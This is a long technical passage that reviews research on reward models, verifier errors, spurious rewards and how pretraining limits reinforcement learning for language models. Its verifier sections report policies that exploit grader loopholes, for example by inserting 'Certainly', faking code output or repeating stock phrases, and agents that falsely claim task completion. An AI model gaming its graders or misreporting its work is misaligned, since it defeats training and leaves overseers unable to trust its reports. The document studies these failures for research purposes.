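To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used a published reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's answers and stored answers from other models. They made a sixth by multiplying the published model's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the answers in the same order but left almost no gaps between their scores.

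The scores were all put on the same overall scale, so a reward variance of 0.63 means that roughly 63% of the variation was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and it does not help training because the baseline subtracts it.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
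| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on stored answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with shrunken gaps improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised true quality faster than training on true quality. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and over-optimisation could reverse them.

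After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on stored ones. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them artificial. In three variants of the experiment, all with a smaller policy and one with a different measure of true quality, the correlation between variance and true gain was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance better predicted how fast the policy raised the reward model's own score, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across all four experiments.

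The researchers also tested four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on several policies. The last three columns give the gain in true quality for three policies with about a billion parameters each.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the team | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
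| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy did best with a different reward model, although the lead for Pythia-1B was within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three policies, and its own scores rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. All four reward models had about half as much variance with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as with the version the team had fine-tuned.

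GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average gain for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters, so the benchmark identified the best reward model for them. These were the largest policies tested, and the paper does not test how strongly the best reward model depends on the policy at the scale of current models.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

When a verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the policy answers correctly. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

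For a policy with a single logit that decides between a right and a wrong answer, the gradient is also p(1 − p). A given change in the logit also moves the probability less near the extremes, so p changes at a rate of p²(1 − p)². At a success rate of 99%, learning is about 640 times slower than at 50%. Dividing the advantages by their spread, as GRPO usually does, reduces this slowdown but cannot help when every sampled answer has the same score. The chance of that in a group of 16 answers is

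$$z(p) = p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

| Success rate | Reward variance | Groups of 16 without any signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 2.8% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 18.5% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 44.0% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 85.1% |

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that this effect ruined. The Indian company Gnani.AI had built a model with about 32 billion parameters for English and eight Indian languages. In an unreleased experimental branch, a language-model judge scored responses to 70% of the prompts, and pass-or-fail verifiers scored responses to the other 30%, which were mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

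The system discarded groups in which all 16 answers had the same score, which removed 35 to 49% of the verifier groups and none of the judge groups. The intended 70:30 mixture of judge to verifier groups became roughly 80:20 in the updates. Replacing the discarded groups also made each step 2.27 times as long as in a run with the judge alone, and the team stopped after 30 steps. The policy almost always solved or almost always missed about 40% of the verifier problems. Raj and colleagues estimate that using only problems of intermediate difficulty would have made discards more than ten times rarer. They missed the problem at first because they monitored only the judge's groups.

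The judge's groups were always kept because it had to rank one answer above another in every comparison. But a difference in scores may not be informative, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can exaggerate it. If half of a group scores 0.50 and the other half 0.51, their advantages become −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had passed. In another experimental branch, the team never divided by less than 0.05, which would reduce these advantages to about ±0.1.

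### Finer ratings

A finer scale can separate answers that would get the same pass-or-fail verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-ended medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. A language-model judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, either with a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or with a rating from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using judges with 3 and 20 billion parameters. A larger model graded the results.

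Ratings produced fewer tied scores than verdicts in all eight training settings, and better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. That overall result is close to chance, but with each judge, the method that was usually more accurate tended to produce worse policies. With the larger judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings but produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

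The differences were small. Even with the larger judge, only three of the eight exceeded the combined run-to-run variation of the two formats, though all three favoured ratings. Ratings were also more consistent when the judge repeated its assessment, which may explain part of their advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for the verdict before the explanation produced the best policies in 12 of 16 cases without consistently reducing ties, so policy quality did not depend only on the spread of the scores.

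### Updating the rater as the policy changes

Because a rater's usefulness depends on the policy, a rater that works well at the start of training may stop working later. Developers can retrain it on the policy's newer answers, but this usually requires new human judgements, so they need to know when retraining is worthwhile. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) built VeriFine, a system designed to detect this.

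The main policy is an 8-billion-parameter driving model that takes video and produces written reasoning and a planned path. The rater, a 2-billion-parameter model, answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the planned action is safe. It learned to imitate Claude Opus 5, a much larger model that follows a written rubric, and is about 300 times faster than Opus.

Every 150 training steps, VeriFine tests the policy on 2,134 driving scenarios that people have checked. A separate judge, which never changes, compares the policy's reasoning with reference answers. If ΔP is the change in this independent score and ΔR is the change in the rater's own score, the system computes

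$$\overline{\Delta P}_t = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\Delta P_{t-k} \qquad\qquad G_t = \big|\Delta R_t - \Delta P_t\big|$$

A low average means progress has stalled, and a large G means the rater's score no longer tracks real improvement. The team set the threshold at 0.5. If a rater gave all the policy's answers nearly the same score, both scores would stop changing, so G would stay small and only the stall would be visible. A stall can also come from the policy or the training data, so it does not prove that the rater is the bottleneck.

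Once triggered, the system collects answers from the latest policy that are hard for the rater to judge, and people score them. A software agent then revises the rubric and keeps a revision only if it matches people's scores better on the new cases and not much worse on the old ones. When progress stops, people review the remaining disagreements and may also correct their own scores. A new small rater then learns from the revised rubric.

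Comparison with the human scores confirmed that the first rater had become unreliable. Its correlation with those scores was 0.72 on ordinary driving scenarios but only 0.07 on harder cases collected from the improved policy. The updated rater reached 0.74 on the same hard cases, so it was possible to judge them.

VeriFine also uses the rater to choose training examples, so each update to the rater changes both the reward and the data. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues trained additional policies on randomly chosen examples. Every run used 25,000 examples and started from the same model, which had an independent score of 60.6.

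| Rater | Random examples | Examples chosen with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second version | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third version | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The column for random examples comes closest to isolating the rater's effect. With the first version of the rater, training left the policy worse than it started. Replacing that version with the third added 9.8 points with random examples but only 4.3 with chosen examples. This interaction of −5.5 means the gains from better data and a better rater partly overlapped. The second update added less than the first in both columns.

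Zhou and colleagues do not report reward variance, and the correlation of 0.07 suggests that the first rater's main problem was ordering the answers wrongly. The independent judge learned from scores that other language models gave using the team's rubric, so it is not fully independent. The planned path's error avoids this weakness because it is measured against what a human driver did. With random examples, upgrading from the first rater to the third reduced the average error from 2.59 to 2.22 metres, still higher than the untrained policy's 2.14. With chosen examples, the third rater reduced the error to 2.12 metres.

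## How rating errors slow learning or cap it

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and cite measurements on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. A rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Whether such errors only slow learning or also cap it depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

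### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, whatever else the answers contain. If the policy is right with probability p, its expected reward is

$$R = t\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

Subtracting the baseline removes the constant f and leaves the true success rate multiplied by Youden's index, J = t − f. If t is larger than f, the policy gets more reward when it is right more often, so training still pushes it toward correct answers. If t equals f, the reward doesn't depend on correctness. If t is smaller than f, the policy gets more reward when it makes more mistakes, so training pushes it toward wrong answers.

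With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8p. With t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, it is 0.4 + 0.2p, so the same improvement in the policy raises the expected reward by only a quarter as much. The weaker signal is also harder to distinguish from noise. If half of the answers are right, the second case requires about 43 times as many answers to measure the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers with the same relative precision.

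Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how this affects the speed of GRPO, which divides the advantages by the standard deviation σ of the scores. For a policy that either gets a problem right or gets it wrong, the success rate changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = R\,(1-R)$$

where τ is training time and η is the learning rate. The table applies this equation to a policy that starts at 20% and has to reach 90%.

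| t | f | J | Training time, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | never gets there |

Any J above zero eventually brings p to 100%, so in this model random errors affect only the speed of learning. This result assumes exact gradients and no Kullback–Leibler penalty. With the penalty, the best policy's odds of a right answer are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(J/β). If the policy starts at 20% and β is 0.1, the limit on p is 99.9% when J is 0.8 but only 65% when J is 0.2. Random errors therefore lower the limit when the objective includes the penalty, and Rad and colleagues prove the same for GRPO.

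### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped some of the verifier's verdicts at random. They used no penalty and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | J | Solved after 1,410 steps |
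|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training changed direction at J = 0, as the formula predicts. The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ because of σ. When the policy is rarely right and the verifier accepts no wrong answers, nearly all scores are zero and σ is small, so each accepted answer has a large advantage. At the untrained model's success rate, the equation predicts that training is more than twice as fast with the verifier that rejects 70% of right answers as with the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. Close to perfect accuracy, it predicts the opposite, so the common advice that false acceptances do more harm may not hold late in training.

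How the errors cluster also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks with some test results inverted. When they inverted the results for 20% of whole groups of answers, the score late in training was within one point of the 0.890 reached with clean tests, although the margin of error allows a loss of almost three points. Inverting the results for 10% of individual answers did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

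Inverting every rating in a group exactly reverses its advantages, so the intact groups outweigh the inverted ones. Individual errors instead scramble the order within groups. With groups of eight and an error rate of 10%, only 43% of groups have no errors.

Tolerance for rating errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the field's impression that training tolerates rating errors may partly reflect one family of models.

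These results show clearly that random errors slow learning, but they provide little evidence of where performance would level off. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still improving.

### When one kind of wrong answer always passes

A systematic error depends on what the answer contains, so the policy can learn to produce answers that trigger it. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Another 1% are wrong but have a feature that always gets them accepted, and the verifier rejects all the rest. On the policy's initial answers, the verifier looks excellent, with t at 90% and f at 1.3%.

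Suppose each update multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e raised to that kind's average score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Updates | Right answers | Wrong answers that always pass | Share of wrong answers accepted (f) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 89% | 7% | 65% | 0.87 |
| 7 | 90% | 9% | 93% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 73% | 27% | 100% | 0.93 |
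| 30 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 12% | 88% | 100% | 0.99 |

At first, right answers and loophole answers both become more common as rejected answers become rarer. But the loophole scores 1.0 on average and a right answer 0.9, so each update makes the loophole more common relative to right answers, and it eventually replaces them. The formula for random errors still holds at each moment, but f is no longer constant. True success peaks when f rises above t and J turns negative. After that, more compute makes the policy worse, even though its score keeps rising.

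If the verifier accepted every right answer, right answers and loophole answers would earn the same reward and keep their initial ratio of 20 to 1. True success would level off at 95%, and more training would not raise it, because all advantages are zero once every answer passes. On a harder problem, where the policy starts with 1% right answers and 20% loophole answers, true success would level off at 5% for the same reason.

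### Experiments with systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such loopholes into a verifier for sums of long decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the true answer. The table shows the share of new problems that each of two policies solved in one attempt after 500 steps.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
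| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts results within 10% of the true one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

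Systematic rejections did little harm here because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese before improving at arithmetic as usual.

Systematically accepting wrong answers lowered the level that training could reach. With the loose tolerance, almost every answer passed after about 50 steps and learning stalled. When the grader accepted answers containing "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly sound reasoning and had no further incentive to improve. When the grader accepted answers containing "python", the policy learned to write fake code followed by a made-up result, and lost its ability to do the sums.

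The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the policies ended up worse. The harm also depended on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that loophole did not affect its learning.

Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step removed the plateaus and left only delays, but preventing the collapse required one at every second step. A little effort spent on better ratings can therefore remove a limit that would remain even after much more training.

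Policies also find loopholes that arise naturally. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted the test results, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the model's ratings rose. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the true score ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached with real tests. Each language-model result comes from a single run, and the real-test result is an average of four. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to exploit its judge's bias toward stock opening phrases, after which 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

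Wrong reference answers are another systematic error, because the verifier applies them every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) replaced correct references with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes and then trained the model on them. Scores were 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points lower with 100%. Training for more than three epochs brought no further improvement, so the errors lowered the plateau rather than just delaying it.

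Zhu and Kang also examined 600 human-written examples of turning questions into database queries and found mistakes in 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected versions.

### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that a policy sometimes improves even with completely random rewards, when J is zero and it should not. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, favours behaviours the model already has. One such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was reasoning in code, which helped it solve mathematics problems.

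Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that the model had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so on a newer benchmark. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability.

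Wu and colleagues found that much of the original apparent gain came from the model getting used to the standard chat formatting, rather than from recall. The untrained model scored much better without that formatting.

*Spurious Rewards* also reported gains of up to 24 points from training on wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. After they removed the correct ones, training did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

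Memorisation may not explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's, but the evidence from Wu and colleagues concerns the test problems. The paper also argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's answers are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, even though the model almost never reasons in code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), models trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens ended at very different accuracies depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction seems to prompt useful behaviour that some random updates then reinforce.

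In all of these explanations, the gain comes from the starting model. On MATH-500, training with an uninformative rater produced about three quarters of the improvement, so replacing it with a perfect one could add only 7.7 points. The score had been low mostly because the model wasn't using what it had learned in pretraining, and almost any training could fix that. The rater did matter on the fresh arithmetic problems. A developer who tested raters with this model on MATH-500 would wrongly conclude that their quality hardly matters.

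### Diminishing returns in the raters themselves

Even when errors are random, each further improvement to a verifier saves less training time. Training time is roughly proportional to 1/J, so raising J from 0.2 to 0.4 halves it, while raising J from 0.8 to 1.0 cuts it by only a fifth.

Measured gains from better verifiers are also often small. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained verifier that was far more accurate than the usual rule-based program but improved the policy by only 0.8 points. In another project, consulting a small language model whenever the rules rejected an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points. *PRIME* found a much closer relation between verifier accuracy and policy improvement, but its verifiers also differed in how well they caught flawed reasoning.

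Better ratings also tend to take more resources to produce. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots, from human supervisors to signals that the robot's own network computes. It concludes that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it comes, the less can be learned about the task from a high score. This is a judgement about broad families of methods, not a measured relationship. A written rule can be reliable and take few resources where it captures the task exactly.

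*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately models rate agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Human annotators labelled 1,019 recorded attempts as successes or failures, and 27 models then judged the same recordings. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. On 284 especially difficult recordings, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, the same as it would have been if it had labelled every attempt a failure.

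The errors were largely systematic. Judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes, usually because the agent falsely claimed to have finished the task. On the difficult recordings, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.8% of the successes and 98.5% of the failures, so its J was 0.003, down from 0.46 on the full set. Claude Opus 4.8 had a J of about 0.40 on the same difficult recordings. A policy trained on such cases with Qwen3-VL-30B's ratings would learn almost nothing about how to complete the tasks, and might learn to make its false claims of success more convincing.

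Sun and colleagues tried several ways to get better verdicts from existing judges. Extra reasoning improved the weakest judge they tested by a few points and the best by almost nothing. Rerunning a judge on the same recordings, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9% of the verdicts. Repetition can average out this random error, but not a shared tendency to accept the agent's claims.

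Voting had the same problem. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time. But the top three judges tended to fail on the same recordings, so their vote was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, and it cost several times as much.

For 99% of the recordings, at least one of the seven judges in the pool gave the correct verdict, but voting could not identify which one. The 99% overstates how much the judges know, because there are only two possible verdicts and at least one of seven judges guessing at random would also be correct 99% of the time.

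Paying for a stronger judge improved accuracy. On the difficult recordings, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time and cost about $100 for the full set, while the best judge that cost less than $3 was right 57.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning can need millions of verdicts, so at these prices even a judge that is right only 70% of the time on difficult cases may be too expensive to train with.

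## How the pretrained model limits reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy writes, so a better rater or more training steps may not help with problems that the pretrained model almost never solves. If reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to do what it could already do, pretraining limits what the finished model can do, but if reinforcement learning can add abilities, it can raise that limit. Experiments from 2025 supported both views, and later ones have begun to show when each holds.

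### The argument from pass@k

If reinforcement learning adds an ability, the trained model should solve problems that its starting model can't solve in any number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this in mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better when both had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

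Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 54%, but pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 60%, so the pass@k curves from before and after training cross. Yue and colleagues saw this kind of shift within a single run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

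A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the starting model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them it had written at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, it had done so for five out of six such problems, which is a very small sample. Code doesn't need this check because a guess hardly ever passes a full set of tests.

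The starting model also solved nearly all the AIME problems that the policy solved. The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of six methods, the policy's pass@1 stayed 43 to 44 points below the starting model's pass@256. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its own base model at every number of attempts.

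### What the argument leaves open

When the starting model's average pass@k overtakes the policy's, training has lost more problems than it gained, but it may still have gained some. No finite number of attempts can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of counting as solved at 256 attempts. Yet a long training run with 100,000 groups of 16 answers to such problems would contain about 160 correct answers to reward. Given enough attempts, however, even random tokens would spell out a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues point out, so pass@k is informative only for numbers of attempts that someone could realistically make.

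The team also measured the perplexity of the policy's answers under the starting model. It was similar to the perplexity of the answers that the starting model was most likely to write. This comparison used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so one new step in an otherwise familiar solution would hardly change it. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single decisive token with a probability of one in a thousand raises perplexity by only 0.7%.

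Some of the lost coverage came from the training recipe. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, and adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty lowered pass@128 considerably. Increasing the variety of the trained model's answers to match the starting model closed only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues did not determine whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the starting model.

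### New combinations of old skills

The main reply is that a new ability can consist of familiar steps in a new combination. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models single functions and then used reinforcement learning on problems that chain those functions. The policies learned to solve combinations they had never seen. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided that the model already knew that task's single steps. Yuan and colleagues report that next-token training on the same data had neither effect. In response to the pass@k argument, a summary posted with the paper states that the policy's lead may shrink on easy problems but widens on hard ones.

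*OMEGA* (2025) reports much less success in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the trained models mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations of skills during training, while *OMEGA* left them out. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

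Rewarding combinations doesn't always work, however. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems. If the fine-tuning data had included chains of two, the model learned to solve the longer ones. Otherwise it made no progress, even though it could solve each problem separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. Resolving the tension requires knowing what a model can do before reinforcement learning starts, which is hard to establish for models trained on vast and mostly undisclosed collections of text.

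### A pipeline built on chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, published in July 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by building the whole pipeline around chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models to continue human games from the website Lichess. They used ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens.

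Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations of a chess position before choosing one. During reinforcement learning, the models attempted chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if they found every move of the solution. The main runs covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, with four sizes ranging from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

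The results fit a joint law for the two stages:

$$R(C_{\mathrm{RL}},N,T) = f\big(L_{\mathrm{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

- R is the policy's pass@1 on fairly difficult puzzles.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- L_pt is the pretraining loss, measured on held-out human games.
- C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.
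- f gives the score at the reference amount, where the last bracket is zero.
- g is the slope, meaning how much the score rises each time the compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold.

The law approximates the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues with a straight line, because most of the runs were too short to show where that curve flattens.

### How pretraining sets the level and the slope

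The fitted form of f is

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85\,L}$$

Each 0.054 reduction in pretraining loss doubles the part of the score above 3.1%. At the reference compute, a model with a loss of 0.50 should reach 24%, and one with a loss of 0.45 should reach 43%. Further reductions become harder as the loss approaches its floor, which Shen and colleagues estimate at 0.412. If the formula held that far, even unlimited pretraining would give a score of only about 68% with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

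Ranking the runs by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by their score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 in magnitude at 10¹⁶ operations and 0.99 at 10²⁰. For the smallest models, the upper end of that range is an extrapolation, because 5,000 training steps of the 20-million-parameter model use less than 10¹⁹ operations by the paper's formula for compute.

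These correlations concern the score at a fixed amount of compute, not the asymptote. Across ten runs with the 20-million-parameter model, the fitted asymptotes ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. For this small model, better pretraining raised the score that reinforcement learning could eventually reach, as well as the speed of progress.

The slope depended mostly on the amount of pretraining data. Ten times as many tokens raised it by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters by 0.4 to 1.4 points, depending on which model size the team left out of the fit. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are therefore complementary. If a developer increases both pretraining tokens and reinforcement learning compute tenfold, the law predicts a gain 1.6 to 1.9 points larger than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone.

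That interaction holds only for puzzles of suitable difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models soon neared a perfect score, so their slopes were low despite better pretraining. The choice of test can change the sign of the interaction, as it can with other scores that have a floor and a ceiling.

The team checked the law by predicting each run from the other 35, with an average error of about two points. When they predicted the largest model's runs using only runs of smaller models, the error rose to 4.8 points, so applying the law to much larger models would be risky.

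### Dividing compute between the two stages

With a fixed compute budget, more pretraining leaves less compute for reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues looked for the best split at each budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the weak pretrained model limited the policy so much that extra reinforcement learning could not make up for it. At larger budgets, further pretraining lowered the loss less and less, and extra compute helped more in reinforcement learning.

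Under the fitted law, the best share for reinforcement learning also rises with model size, from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model does. Scores change little near the optimum, so these percentages are less reliable than the trend.

Beyond the measured range, the trend is partly a result of the law's assumptions. Under the law, reinforcement learning gains the same amount from every tenfold increase in compute, without limit, while pretraining loss has a floor. If reinforcement learning also levels off, its best share of the compute budget may stop rising. The budgets are also measured in arithmetic operations, and the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time in the two stages.

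How to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 at every model size, but it clearly raised pass@16 only at the smallest. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A developer who plans to generate many answers and select one with a verifier should therefore put more compute into pretraining than one whose users see a single answer.

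### Which moves became more likely

A policy could improve just by becoming more decisive. Pure sharpening of this kind would raise all the old probabilities to the same power and rescale them:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Here a is a move and s is a position. If α is 2, a move that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Shen and colleagues tested this on a 50-million-parameter model by averaging its move probabilities over 128 samples of reasoning per puzzle. After 750 steps, the best-fitting α was 1.35, so the policy had sharpened on average. But this sharpening accounted for only 17% of the change in its probabilities.

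On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's three most likely moves before training, and training made it more likely. On hard puzzles, training more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three than it did on easy ones, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the model's top choice while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These two effects partly cancel, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved.

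Both sides of the debate can find support here. A move to which the starting model gives a 3% probability has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, so the model could already play it. But if a solution needs three such moves in a row, the starting model would find it only about once in 37,000 attempts. A policy that learns from other puzzles to prefer moves like these can solve a puzzle that the starting model would practically never solve.

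### What chess cannot show

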